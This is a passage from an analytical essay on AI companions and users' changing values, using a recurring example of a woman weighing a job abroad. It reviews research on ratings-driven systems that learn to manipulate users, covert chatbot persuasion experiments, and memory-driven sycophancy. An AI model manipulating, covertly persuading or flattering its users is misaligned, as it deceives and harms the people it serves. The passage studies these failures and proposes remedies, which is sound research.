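Earp and colleagues, Funer and Hempeler, and Marchegiani disagree about predictors, but all rank a deliberate advance decision above a prediction. The same ranking makes sense for a companion. If Ines has said how she wants it to handle a conflict between her old and new wishes, her instruction should count for more than anything it has inferred about her.

None of the positions gives an old statement authority just because a system has stored it. Past values should count now when the person meant to bind themselves, when they owe something to their earlier self for sacrifices it made, or when no later version of them can speak for them. Ines's sentence from age 30 could count only because of her sacrifices, and even Pettigrew would give it only some weight.

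Writers also agree that a passing urge deserves less deference than a settled view. Pettigrew's account of Bill depends on this, and so does the best argument for holding Alice to her diet. Dresser applies a similar standard to past wishes when she worries that people write directives without understanding dementia, since a firm wish can still rest on a poor grasp of what it involves.

When the selves disagree, there may still be a step that none of them would object to. Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI system should influence someone only if every version of that person, including versions they might become, would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. They acknowledge that this rule is often too cautious, because doing nothing may be the only option that meets it. Recommending the job to Ines would fail the rule, since two of her three selves score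 it below zero. But helping her ask the firm for a later start date might pass. It would keep the job open, as she would have wanted at 30, give her time with her father now, and leave her with less to regret at 50.

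## How a companion can hold people to old values or push them to new ones

Besides working out what Ines values and which of her values should count, a companion she talks with every day for years may also change those values. If it keeps describing her as someone who puts her career first, she could stay that way longer than she otherwise would. If its maker trains it on satisfaction ratings, it could get higher ratings by making her easier to satisfy.

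### When changing the person pays

Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed *reward function*, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person likes it. Training then searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. In their model, a person's preferences, beliefs and moods make up a *cognitive state*, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the outside world.

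In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. In his original state, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100.

Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them. The first piece of conspiracy content lowers that sum by 100 points, and every later piece raises it by 100.

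| Steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it shows conspiracy content every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, changing Bob produces a higher score, although he would have objected at the start. An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every optimal policy changes the person in a way that doing nothing would not. Nobody has to tell the system to manipulate Bob, because doing so already increases the sum it is maximizing.

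Influence that many people would welcome can produce the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is moving she is glad of the nudges. A formula that uses only the ratings has to treat Bob and Diana alike. If a companion talked Ines into the job abroad and she loved it a year later, her ratings wouldn't show whether she was more like Bob or Diana.

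Adding up ratings can lead to a result that nobody wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence, they rate them at 25 and 20. The person would rather be left alone both before and after, but the system still scores higher by influencing them, because they now rate everything higher. A companion trained on ratings could likewise score higher by making Ines a more generous rater, without giving her anything she prefers.

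### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead. The objectives differ in which of the person's selves judges the system's actions.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | It can pay to win over the final self by any means |
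| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can hold the person to old values, or lead them into a life they dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the system | It gives up on helping the person improve beyond that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they change | It may leave the system almost nothing it can do |
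| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | It still rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers the right one | Someone has to choose that self, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | It may allow only inaction |

The real-time reward objective led the system to change Bob. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks optimize something similar, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Final reward is worse for Bob because it ignores his original self's objections, so changing him raises the reward from the first step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can do well in such comparisons by flattering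 people or hiding information.

Serving the person's first reward function removes the system's incentive to change later ratings, because it will never use them, but it can cause *value lock-in*, in which a system keeps a person at old values that they would otherwise have left. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes. Its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content and to draw him back in if he loses interest, because only his first ratings count. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, since a locked-in Bob will say he is happy as he is.

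If a companion took "My career comes first" as Ines's reward function, it would treat her refusals at 41 as lapses to correct. Even if it asked her every year whether the sentence was still true, she might say yes partly because it had spent the year encouraging her to live by it.

An assistant that serves a person's first reward function can also push them to new values. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's story of a young man who wanted to be a poet. In their version, Derek has this ambition but would never act on it alone, so the assistant motivates him until he becomes a poet. He then dislikes the life and rates every further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

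ParetoUD, introduced earlier, requires every self to find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This prevents all these failures, but in Bob's case it also rules out everything except inaction. His original self rates even one piece of conspiracy content 110 points worse than doing nothing, so he vetoes it. Diana's tired self also vetoes the nudges, so she stays on the couch. A lifelong companion would face many more vetoes because Ines could become many different people, and the rule counts all of them, including selves that only manipulation could produce.

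A designer might instead limit how far ahead the system plans. Bob is safe from a system that plans only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases, influencing a person always increases total ratings over a long enough period if the changed person would give higher ratings on average from then on. This is a reason not to train a companion to maximise its user's satisfaction over a lifetime.

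Planning over a short period brings other problems. Clickbait wins attention now but loses trust later, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. Such a system may also plan further ahead than it appears to. If a video site picks each video to maximise the length of the whole visit, and keeps retraining on the results, it can end up with a policy that plans ahead. A companion could develop in the same way if its maker rewarded each reply for keeping subscribers.

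These are toy examples in which the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

### A companion that pulls people towards their past

Lock-in can also occur when the assistant has no reward to maximise. In the simulated society of Tomašev and colleagues, each assistant estimates its user's values with the moving average described earlier, and everything it says reflects that estimate. Because the estimate is an average of the user's past values, the assistant draws the user back towards those values.

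The model also includes an *environment*, meaning the values that would serve the person best in their current circumstances. At each step:

- the companion's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's values;
- the person's values move a fraction α of the way towards the companion's estimate;
- they also move a fraction w of the way towards the environment, as the person learns from experience.

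The full simulation adds the influence of friends and some random exploration. Without those, we can use a little algebra to find how far the person falls behind. If the environment moves by a steady amount v at each step, the person and the companion eventually move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind the environment.

1. As in the earlier calculation, the companion's estimate settles v/λ behind the person.
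2. The person moves forward by w times their lag behind the environment, while the companion pulls them back by α times v/λ. The difference must also equal v, so w × lag − αv/λ = v.
3. Solving for the lag gives (α + λ)v/(λw).

With Tomašev and colleagues' default settings, where α and λ are 0.1 and w is 0.05, the lag is 40v. Without the pull, it would be 20v, so the companion doubles it. The table also shows what their equations imply after a sudden change in the environment, if the person and companion start in agreement.

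| Pull α | Learning speed λ | Person's lag behind the environment | Companion's distance from the person | Steps for the person to get halfway after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20v | 10v | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40v | 10v | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120v | 10v | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24v | 2v | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40v | 2v | 27 |

In the first three rows, the companion is equally close to the person however hard it pulls. A companion that holds Ines back could therefore describe her as accurately as one that leaves her alone. The long-term test proposed earlier compares the companion's account with the person's own, so it could miss the pull completely.

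Faster learning reduces the lag because the companion then pulls the person towards more recent values. But in the earlier example, a slow learning speed of about 0.055 worked best for values. If the companion pulls with a strength of 0.1, that speed gives a lag of 56v. The best speed for measuring Ines's values may therefore be too slow once the measurement affects her.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in a whole population. They counted the steps until average *utility*, their measure of how well people were doing, returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the pull grew stronger, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run of 150 steps, the environment changed drastically at step 30. People with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with a pull of 0.5 remained far behind and kept using their assistants, which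 still matched them well. The researchers call this a *trust trap*.

"Trap" may be too strong a word, because the equations imply that the person always catches up eventually if the environment stays still after the change. After 120 steps, a single person with a pull of 0.5 would still have about 37 per cent of the distance to go, compared with 6 per cent for a pull of 0.1. But if catching up took Ines ten years, she would have made the decision about the job abroad long before then.

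Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the companion's pull when the person's values fall behind the environment, while also speeding up the companion's learning. If only the pull weakens, the companion's estimate of the person's values stays out of date and later pulls the person back. The remedy depends on how far the person's values are from the environment, which a real companion can't observe, and the researchers accept that it would need some substitute measure.

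The researchers extend the model to cover a push towards new values. Companies train assistants on their own principles, so in the extension those principles also pull on the companion's estimate. If that pull is also 0.1 and the other settings keep their defaults, the person ends up halfway between the environment and the company's principles. Unlike the lag, this shift remains even when the environment stops changing, and it pulls every user towards the same point.

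### What the lag calculation leaves out

The model measures how well people do by how closely their values fit the environment, so keeping up is good by definition. If Ines's firm came to expect everyone to work weekends, accepting this would count as progress under the model. A companion that reminded her what she used to care about could help her resist. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to old values could protect people when a society turns against human rights, and that the model can't distinguish such a change from a good one.

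The model also gives steadiness no benefit. Nobody in it keeps a promise, finishes a long project or has children who rely on a parent staying the same. The researchers prove that when the environment drifts steadily, any pull leaves people worse off and a stronger pull is always worse, but this nearly follows from assuming that steadiness has no benefit. The proof also leaves out random fluctuations, against which a pull towards the average could help. If Ines had a terrible month and began to doubt everything she cared about, a companion that remembered the previous eleven years might steady her.

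The calculation still shows how the pull and the learning speed work together. It can't show how large the effect would be, because the default pull of 0.1 is a simulation setting, not a measurement. That setting assumes that a companion affects people's values twice as strongly as their own experience does.

### How far conversations with AI move people

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to measuring the pull in everyday use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some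 of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

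Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up, and 40 per cent of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. But this explains only some of the gap, because even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would be only about 0.057 standard deviations among them. The chatbot was also supposed to mention basic income only in passing, at most once a session, and a passing remark probably persuades less than a full discussion.

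These results are less reassuring about a companion than about politics. Ines may never discuss basic income, but she talks about work and family every week, so a companion that favored one view of them would have many more chances to influence her. When she asks about the promotion, she starts the kind of focused conversation that changed people's views most.

It also matters whether a small effect builds up over time. In the Dutch study described earlier, the average importance of achievement fell by 0.015 standard deviations a year, so a shift of 0.034 would equal more than two years of that change. The comparison is loose, because an opinion about a policy is easier to change than a value. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, and if it doesn't accumulate, even decades of such remarks might change little.

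Conversations with a chatbot can change people's attitudes for weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with GPT-4o changed British adults' political views, and that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

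Influence can also correct mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Few people would want to prevent this kind of influence, which is the reverse of what happened to Bob.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested something closer to values. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and then discussed some of those acts with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment if the participant had rated an act above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for a stricter one if they had rated it below.

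| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they didn't notice its aim. But the persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on a second attempt anyway. The comparison cases started near the middle, so they are a poor check on this effect, although Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled it out. The title also claims more than the study measured, because someone who judges one manager less harshly may still care about fairness as much as before.

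A companion can also change how much people want to rely on it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. Each experiment used only one short interaction. If the same happened over years, Ines might talk about her father with her companion instead of with her brother, and she would lose someone who could question the companion's view of her.

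*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people's conversations with an AI for a month. The rate at which they agreed with it rose from 23.0 to 28.5 per cent, while independent thinking stayed at around 7 per cent. They may have come to rely more on the AI, or the AI may have been right. Neither this study nor the others measured whether an assistant changes what people value over several years.

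### When influence is acceptable

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so the aim should be to govern that influence. They propose five limits on how a system may change a person:

- *Inner coherence:* it should not set the person's wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement:* looking back, the person should approve of the course things took.
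- *Bounded influence:* it should not change the person's preferences by too much or too quickly, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity:* it should not increase the factual errors behind what the person wants.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest to check. Ines could estimate the chance that her father's treatment will end by the summer, and someone could later compare her estimate with what happened. The check works only for beliefs someone thinks to ask about. A companion could mention three colleagues who flourished abroad and leave out five who came home early. Ines would then overestimate the chance of doing well abroad, even though everything the companion said was true.

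Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the companion may have shaped the self who looks back. Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, would approve of everything that led him to become one. Inner coherence can also go wrong, because a companion could end Ines's conflict between her father and her career by persuading her to care less about one of them.

Bounded influence is supposed to prevent that kind of persuasion, but it needs a baseline, and nobody can observe how Ines would have changed without her companion. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention for many systems and a human tutor for a teaching system. They accept that a baseline of no intervention suits some people badly, such as someone with an addiction, who may need to change. They leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of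 preferences and how much change to allow.

Kanwal and Tran also separate what the AI does from how its designers present it. This distinction matters because someone who checks only a chatbot's replies can miss what brought a subject up. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and within three weeks the share had almost doubled.

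A company could estimate its companion's average influence by giving a random group of users a version without a profile and following both groups for years. The study would have to be large. Velez and colleagues had final answers from 2,566 people and could barely detect their effect, even though they had chosen which way each person should move. A companion's unplanned influence might make some users more ambitious and others less, and the average would hide both changes. Lock-in would be easier to find because its direction is predictable. Users with a profile should stay closer to the values recorded in it at the start.

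## How memory makes assistants agree too readily

A companion can mislead Ines about her values without changing them. If it has stored "My career comes first", it may tell her that the promotion sounds right for her only because of that sentence. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user instead of telling the truth or giving good advice. Most research on it covers single conversations, in which the user states an opinion and the model goes along with it. With memory, the model can go along with an opinion from a conversation the user has long forgotten.

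### How a stored belief becomes an answer

Suppose an assistant has noted that a user learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The note describes the user, but it also supplies an answer if the user later asks whether the wall is visible. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added misleading memories like this one to factual questions. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent, and the share of its answers that followed the misleading cue rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent.

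Extracting notes from a conversation can make an assistant agree more readily by keeping what the user said and dropping the assistant's reply. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view, then tested models on a related question. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 could answer correctly unaided, it switched to the user's mistaken view 5.7 per cent of the time after reading the whole conversation, and 41.2 per cent of the time when given only notes from Mem0, a memory system.

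With Mem0, the rate was about the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user or pushed back, but it fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the user admitted the mistake. Ines has never taken back what she said at 30. If the companion raised doubts at the time, its notes may include what she said but not those doubts.

### Agreeing with a person or adopting their outlook

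*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive approval, such as telling Ines she did nothing wrong when she missed her father's appointment for a meeting. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of someone's outlook, which a companion could do by describing the job abroad entirely in terms of pay and status, without telling her she is right.

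To test both, the researchers had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks. On average, each student made 90 queries, which produced about 34,000 tokens of conversation. Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

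| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations, in points | Change with a memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect on agreement than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated conversations also raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three models, so part of the effect doesn't come from knowing the person. The profile didn't increase agreement in GPT-5.1, though in Bensal and colleagues' tests GPT-5.2 was very susceptible to notes.

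To measure perspective sycophancy, the students rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Access to a student's conversations made no reliable difference by itself. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved closer to the student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is a problem for a lifelong companion, because understanding Ines's outlook better also makes it easier to mirror.

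### The same questions with and without memory

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models invented memories and 200 questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on about 98 per cent of them. That figure is weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures, and counted a question as failed if at least one of three answers was bad.

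In one control experiment, five models answered the same questions without any memories and still failed about 30 per cent of the time, so memory is not the only cause. That figure may be too high, because the AI judge could see the memories and may have marked an answer as echoing a belief the model had never received. In another control, on 50 questions, the researchers replaced the memories with ones from other cases. Failure rates fell from 59–100 per cent to 6–42 per cent, which suggests that the content of the memories matters, not just their presence.

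*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect with a broader set of questions. It used 3,298 messages, each designed to lead a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average across 14 models, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation came between the profile and the question, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by only 3.9 points.

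Sycophancy is one of three kinds of *over-personalisation* that Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, describe:

- *Irrelevance* is bringing personal details into an answer that doesn't need them.
- *Repetition* is giving nearly the same answer to different questions because the same memories shape each one.
- *Sycophancy* includes accepting the user's factual errors, always taking the user's side in moral or social disputes, and confirming memories that don't exist.

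Adding memory lowered models' scores on the benchmark by 26 to 61 per cent. The models are fairly old, but their tendency to accept a user's false memories is a serious concern for anyone tracking values. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 at resisting false memories without a memory system, and between 22 and 27 with one. If Ines came to believe that she had always put her family first, a companion with this weakness might agree, even though its record showed the opposite.

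### How an old ambition could confirm itself

Agreement could also corrupt the record, in a loop like this:

1. The companion stores Ines's sentence when she is 30.
2. When she is 41, it begins an answer about her workload with "Since your career comes first".
3. Ines is tired and has a different question in mind, so she says "Yes, I suppose" and moves on.
4. The companion records that Ines, at 41, confirmed that her career comes first.
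5. It writes a more confident profile, which makes it more likely to repeat the claim.

In the lock-in model, the companion pulls Ines's values back towards her past. In this case, her values can change freely, but the record stops showing the change. The loop also obscures the best clue that her eleven-year-old statement is out of date, its age, by adding a recent confirmation. A system that favours recent evidence would then give the statement even more weight.

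Misreading Ines's politeness can cause a large error. In the earlier example, three refusals during a possible hard stretch left a 51 per cent probability that her priorities had changed. Suppose she would say yes to the companion's remark 90 per cent of the time if her priorities hadn't changed. The companion assumes she would say yes only 30 per cent of the time if they had, but because she is polite, she would actually say yes 80 per cent of the time.

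| Times Ines says yes | Companion's estimate that she has changed | Estimate that allows for politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 4% | 42% |

Nobody seems to have tested the whole loop, so it remains an inference. The closest test is *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that write their own notes. In one case, a user insists that discarding belongings is never right, and the agent saves this as a preference. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent recommends cataloguing every item.

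Across 16 models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 per cent of runs when the agent had saved it, and in 35.6 per cent when it hadn't. Some of that gap may be because agents tend to save claims they already accept. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent's note also stated the claim more authoritatively than the user had. Newer models failed much less often overall (13 to 15 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, compared with 53 to 71 per cent for GPT-5.5), but a saved note still more than doubled the newer generation's failure rate.

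These experiments follow a user's claim into a note and then into a later answer, but they don't show whether the user's reply to that answer becomes new evidence for the claim. A company could test this by having its companion mention an old value to a random half of users, then asking everyone to describe their priorities in their own words. If the first group's profiles gave the old value a higher confidence rating but those users didn't emphasize it more in their own descriptions, the companion would be treating replies to its own reminders as new evidence.

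Deployed memory systems are also biased towards keeping what they have, according to *The Personalization Mirage* (2026). In the paper's own test, the model was told to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Ines's polite refusals don't directly contradict "My career comes first". Even a clear update may not be enough to displace the old value. When Xiang and colleagues tested a small model on changed preferences, it answered correctly 53 per cent of the time if Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, but 26 per cent if it retrieved both.

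Labelling the source of each entry, as suggested earlier, is only a partial safeguard. *Reglos* (2026) stores each fact with its source messages and a label showing whether it is the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. But "Yes, I suppose" could still be labelled as Ines's own belief. The companion should also record that it suggested the answer, and give her agreement very little weight.

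### What the remedies cost

Researchers have tried changing which memories reach the model, how the system writes them and what instructions come with them. The table shows results before and after each change. To measure how useful memory was, Pulipaka and colleagues looked at how often models made full use of helpful memories, while Bensal and colleagues used a recall test.

| Remedy | Tested by | Sycophantic answers | Useful memory |
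|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on only memories very similar to the question | Pulipaka and colleagues | 88% → 14% | 80% → 3% |
| Let a second model choose the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | Almost unchanged | 81% → 73% |
| Warn that memories may be opinions or mistakes | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% → 26.5% | 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's replies too | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% → 20.3% | 73.6% → 75.2% |
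| Store summaries of both sides instead of notes | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% → 12.8% | 73.6% → 75.7% |

The similarity filter works mainly by removing nearly all memory. It could backfire for Ines, because a search by similarity tends to find her old sentence and miss her father's illness.

Summaries did best and improved recall slightly. However, Bensal and colleagues had no way of updating them, and expect them to work less well as contradictory claims build up. When the notes also covered the assistant's replies, they often recorded the assistant's correction as part of the user's own view, so a companion would have to keep its corrections separate from the user's views.

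Instructions gave mixed results. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it became much better at following evidence that conflicted with a memory in the full conversation, but its scores for useful personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to write a more careful instruction, which told models to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones and not to treat a user's beliefs as facts. It offered a better balance, but mostly because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded well.

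Once a bad note is in the record, correcting the companion in conversation may not be enough. Mao and colleagues found that editing the note worked better, but it lowered the failure rate only from 36.3 to 30.3 per cent in one agent system and from 37.9 to 31.6 per cent in the other. A strong instruction against saving the claim removed the extra failures, but a companion that never saved such claims would learn little about what Ines values.

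Training can make a model more or less likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge that graded its answers on values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce it.

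### When adapting is what the person wants

A defender of memory can reply that people want an assistant to adapt to them. If Ines prefers window seats, booking one isn't flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow for this by counting agreement as a failure only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Jain and colleagues suggest that some mirroring may help in personal advice but not in explanations of politics. They want assistants to take account of how people see themselves and still give constructive criticism.

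People don't always prefer the personalised answer, however. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared two answers to their own past questions, one written with the assistant's memories of them and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without 41.9 per cent. When the instructions encouraged as much personalisation as possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. Automated judges chose the answers with memory much more often than the participants did, so a company that relied on such judges could personalise more than its users want.

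A model trained on the participants' choices correctly predicted which answer they would prefer 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for an AI judge without that training. A company could use these predictions to teach an assistant when to leave memories out. But people can prefer an answer because it flatters them, so the company would also need to check during training whether the advice was sound.

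The line is harder to draw for Ines because her question is about her own life, and her values should affect the answer. "Since your career comes first, you should accept" might have been good personalisation when she was 30. At 41, the same words could be sycophantic, even though the stored sentence is relevant and she did say it. Xiang and colleagues test changed preferences, but only in conversations where the user has already revealed the new one. Ines hasn't, so the companion would do better to mention the sentence as something she said at 30 than to base its advice on it.

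## When to act, when to ask and when to leave the matter alone

A companion that suspects a change in someone's values can keep acting on the old value, act on the new one, or ask. Suppose it has estimated the probability p that the value has changed, as described earlier. Each option then has an expected cost:

- **Act on the old value:** p times the harm of following a value the person has left behind.
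- **Act on the new value:** (1 − p) times the harm of treating the person as changed when they haven't.
- **Ask:** c, the cost of the interruption and of the effort to answer.

The companion should choose the option with the lowest cost. Here are three decisions about Ines, with c set at 1 and both mistakes equally harmful:

| Decision | p | Harm of a mistake | Old value | New value | Ask | Choice |
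|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to advise about the promotion | 0.39 | 10 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1 | Ask |
| Whether to mention a networking event | 0.39 | 2 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1 | Keep the old value |
| Whether to keep Saturdays free in next month's plan | 0.85 | 5 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 1 | Act on the new value |

When both mistakes do the same harm H, asking does the least expected harm if p is between c/H and 1 − c/H. If c is 1, that range is 10 to 90 per cent for a harm of 10, but for a harm of 2 asking is never the best choice.

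An overconfident estimate can stop the companion from asking when it should. The 0.85 in the last row ignores the possibility of a hard stretch. With the corrected estimate of 0.51, the three losses are 2.55, 2.45 and 1, so the companion should ask.

People seem to follow a similar rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose how a bartender should reply when a customer asks what drinks there are. They chose to ask about the customer's tastes more often when the tastes were unclear and the menu was long. When the menu was short, they tended to list everything. Similarly, if there are only two likely explanations, a companion can say what it would suggest in each case. In a second experiment with 120 people, participants were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door, but uncertainty had a larger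 effect than the seriousness of the mistake.

### What a question is worth

The simple rule assumes that the answer settles the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general version in *Value of Information*. For each possible question, their system considers the likely answers, works out what it would do after each, and compares the expected result with that of acting now. It asks the best question only if the improvement exceeds c. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the same comparison.

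Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But they set the penalty for asking a question themselves, and each task had a correct answer. Nobody has measured how much a question about her father would burden Ines, and she may not have an answer yet.

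The general version also shows why leading questions are of little use. Suppose the companion asks, "Your career still comes first, doesn't it?" As in the earlier politeness example, Ines says yes 90 per cent of the time if her priorities haven't changed and 80 per cent if they have. The companion keeps the old value if she says yes and acts on the new one if she says no. With p at 0.39 and a harm of 10, the question reduces expected harm only from 3.9 to 3.73. That reduction of 0.17 is well below the burden of asking, which is 1. A question she answered with complete accuracy would reduce expected harm by the full 3.9.

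### When to leave the matter alone

A question has no value if no answer would change what the companion does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) derives this formally, and the principle applies to most of Ines's requests. When she wants help wording a refusal, the same polite email will do whether she is tired, needed at the hospital or rethinking her life. The companion should write it without asking why.

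A companion should also be slow to raise what it knows. Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed users of AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up*. One user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because of a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted something iced and got a reminder not to have cold drinks. The researchers suggest four ways to handle a memory: ignore it, let it shape the answer without mentioning it, mention it, or first ask permission with a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the memory.

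They wrote these into a set of instructions and compared five models' replies with and without them. Two AI judges preferred the replies written with the instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. No users rated the replies, and the judges often disagreed, so this is weak evidence that users would prefer those replies.

The instructions could also make a model too cautious. One simulated user was sleeping badly over "that thing", and the record contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Given the instructions, one model said it couldn't tell what the user meant. Without them, the same model named both causes and asked which was closer, and both judges preferred that reply.

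### Why irreversible acts need a stricter rule

If the companion wrongly keeps Ines's Saturdays free, she will probably notice within a week and tell it, but if it wrongly accepts the job on her behalf, she may not be able to undo that.

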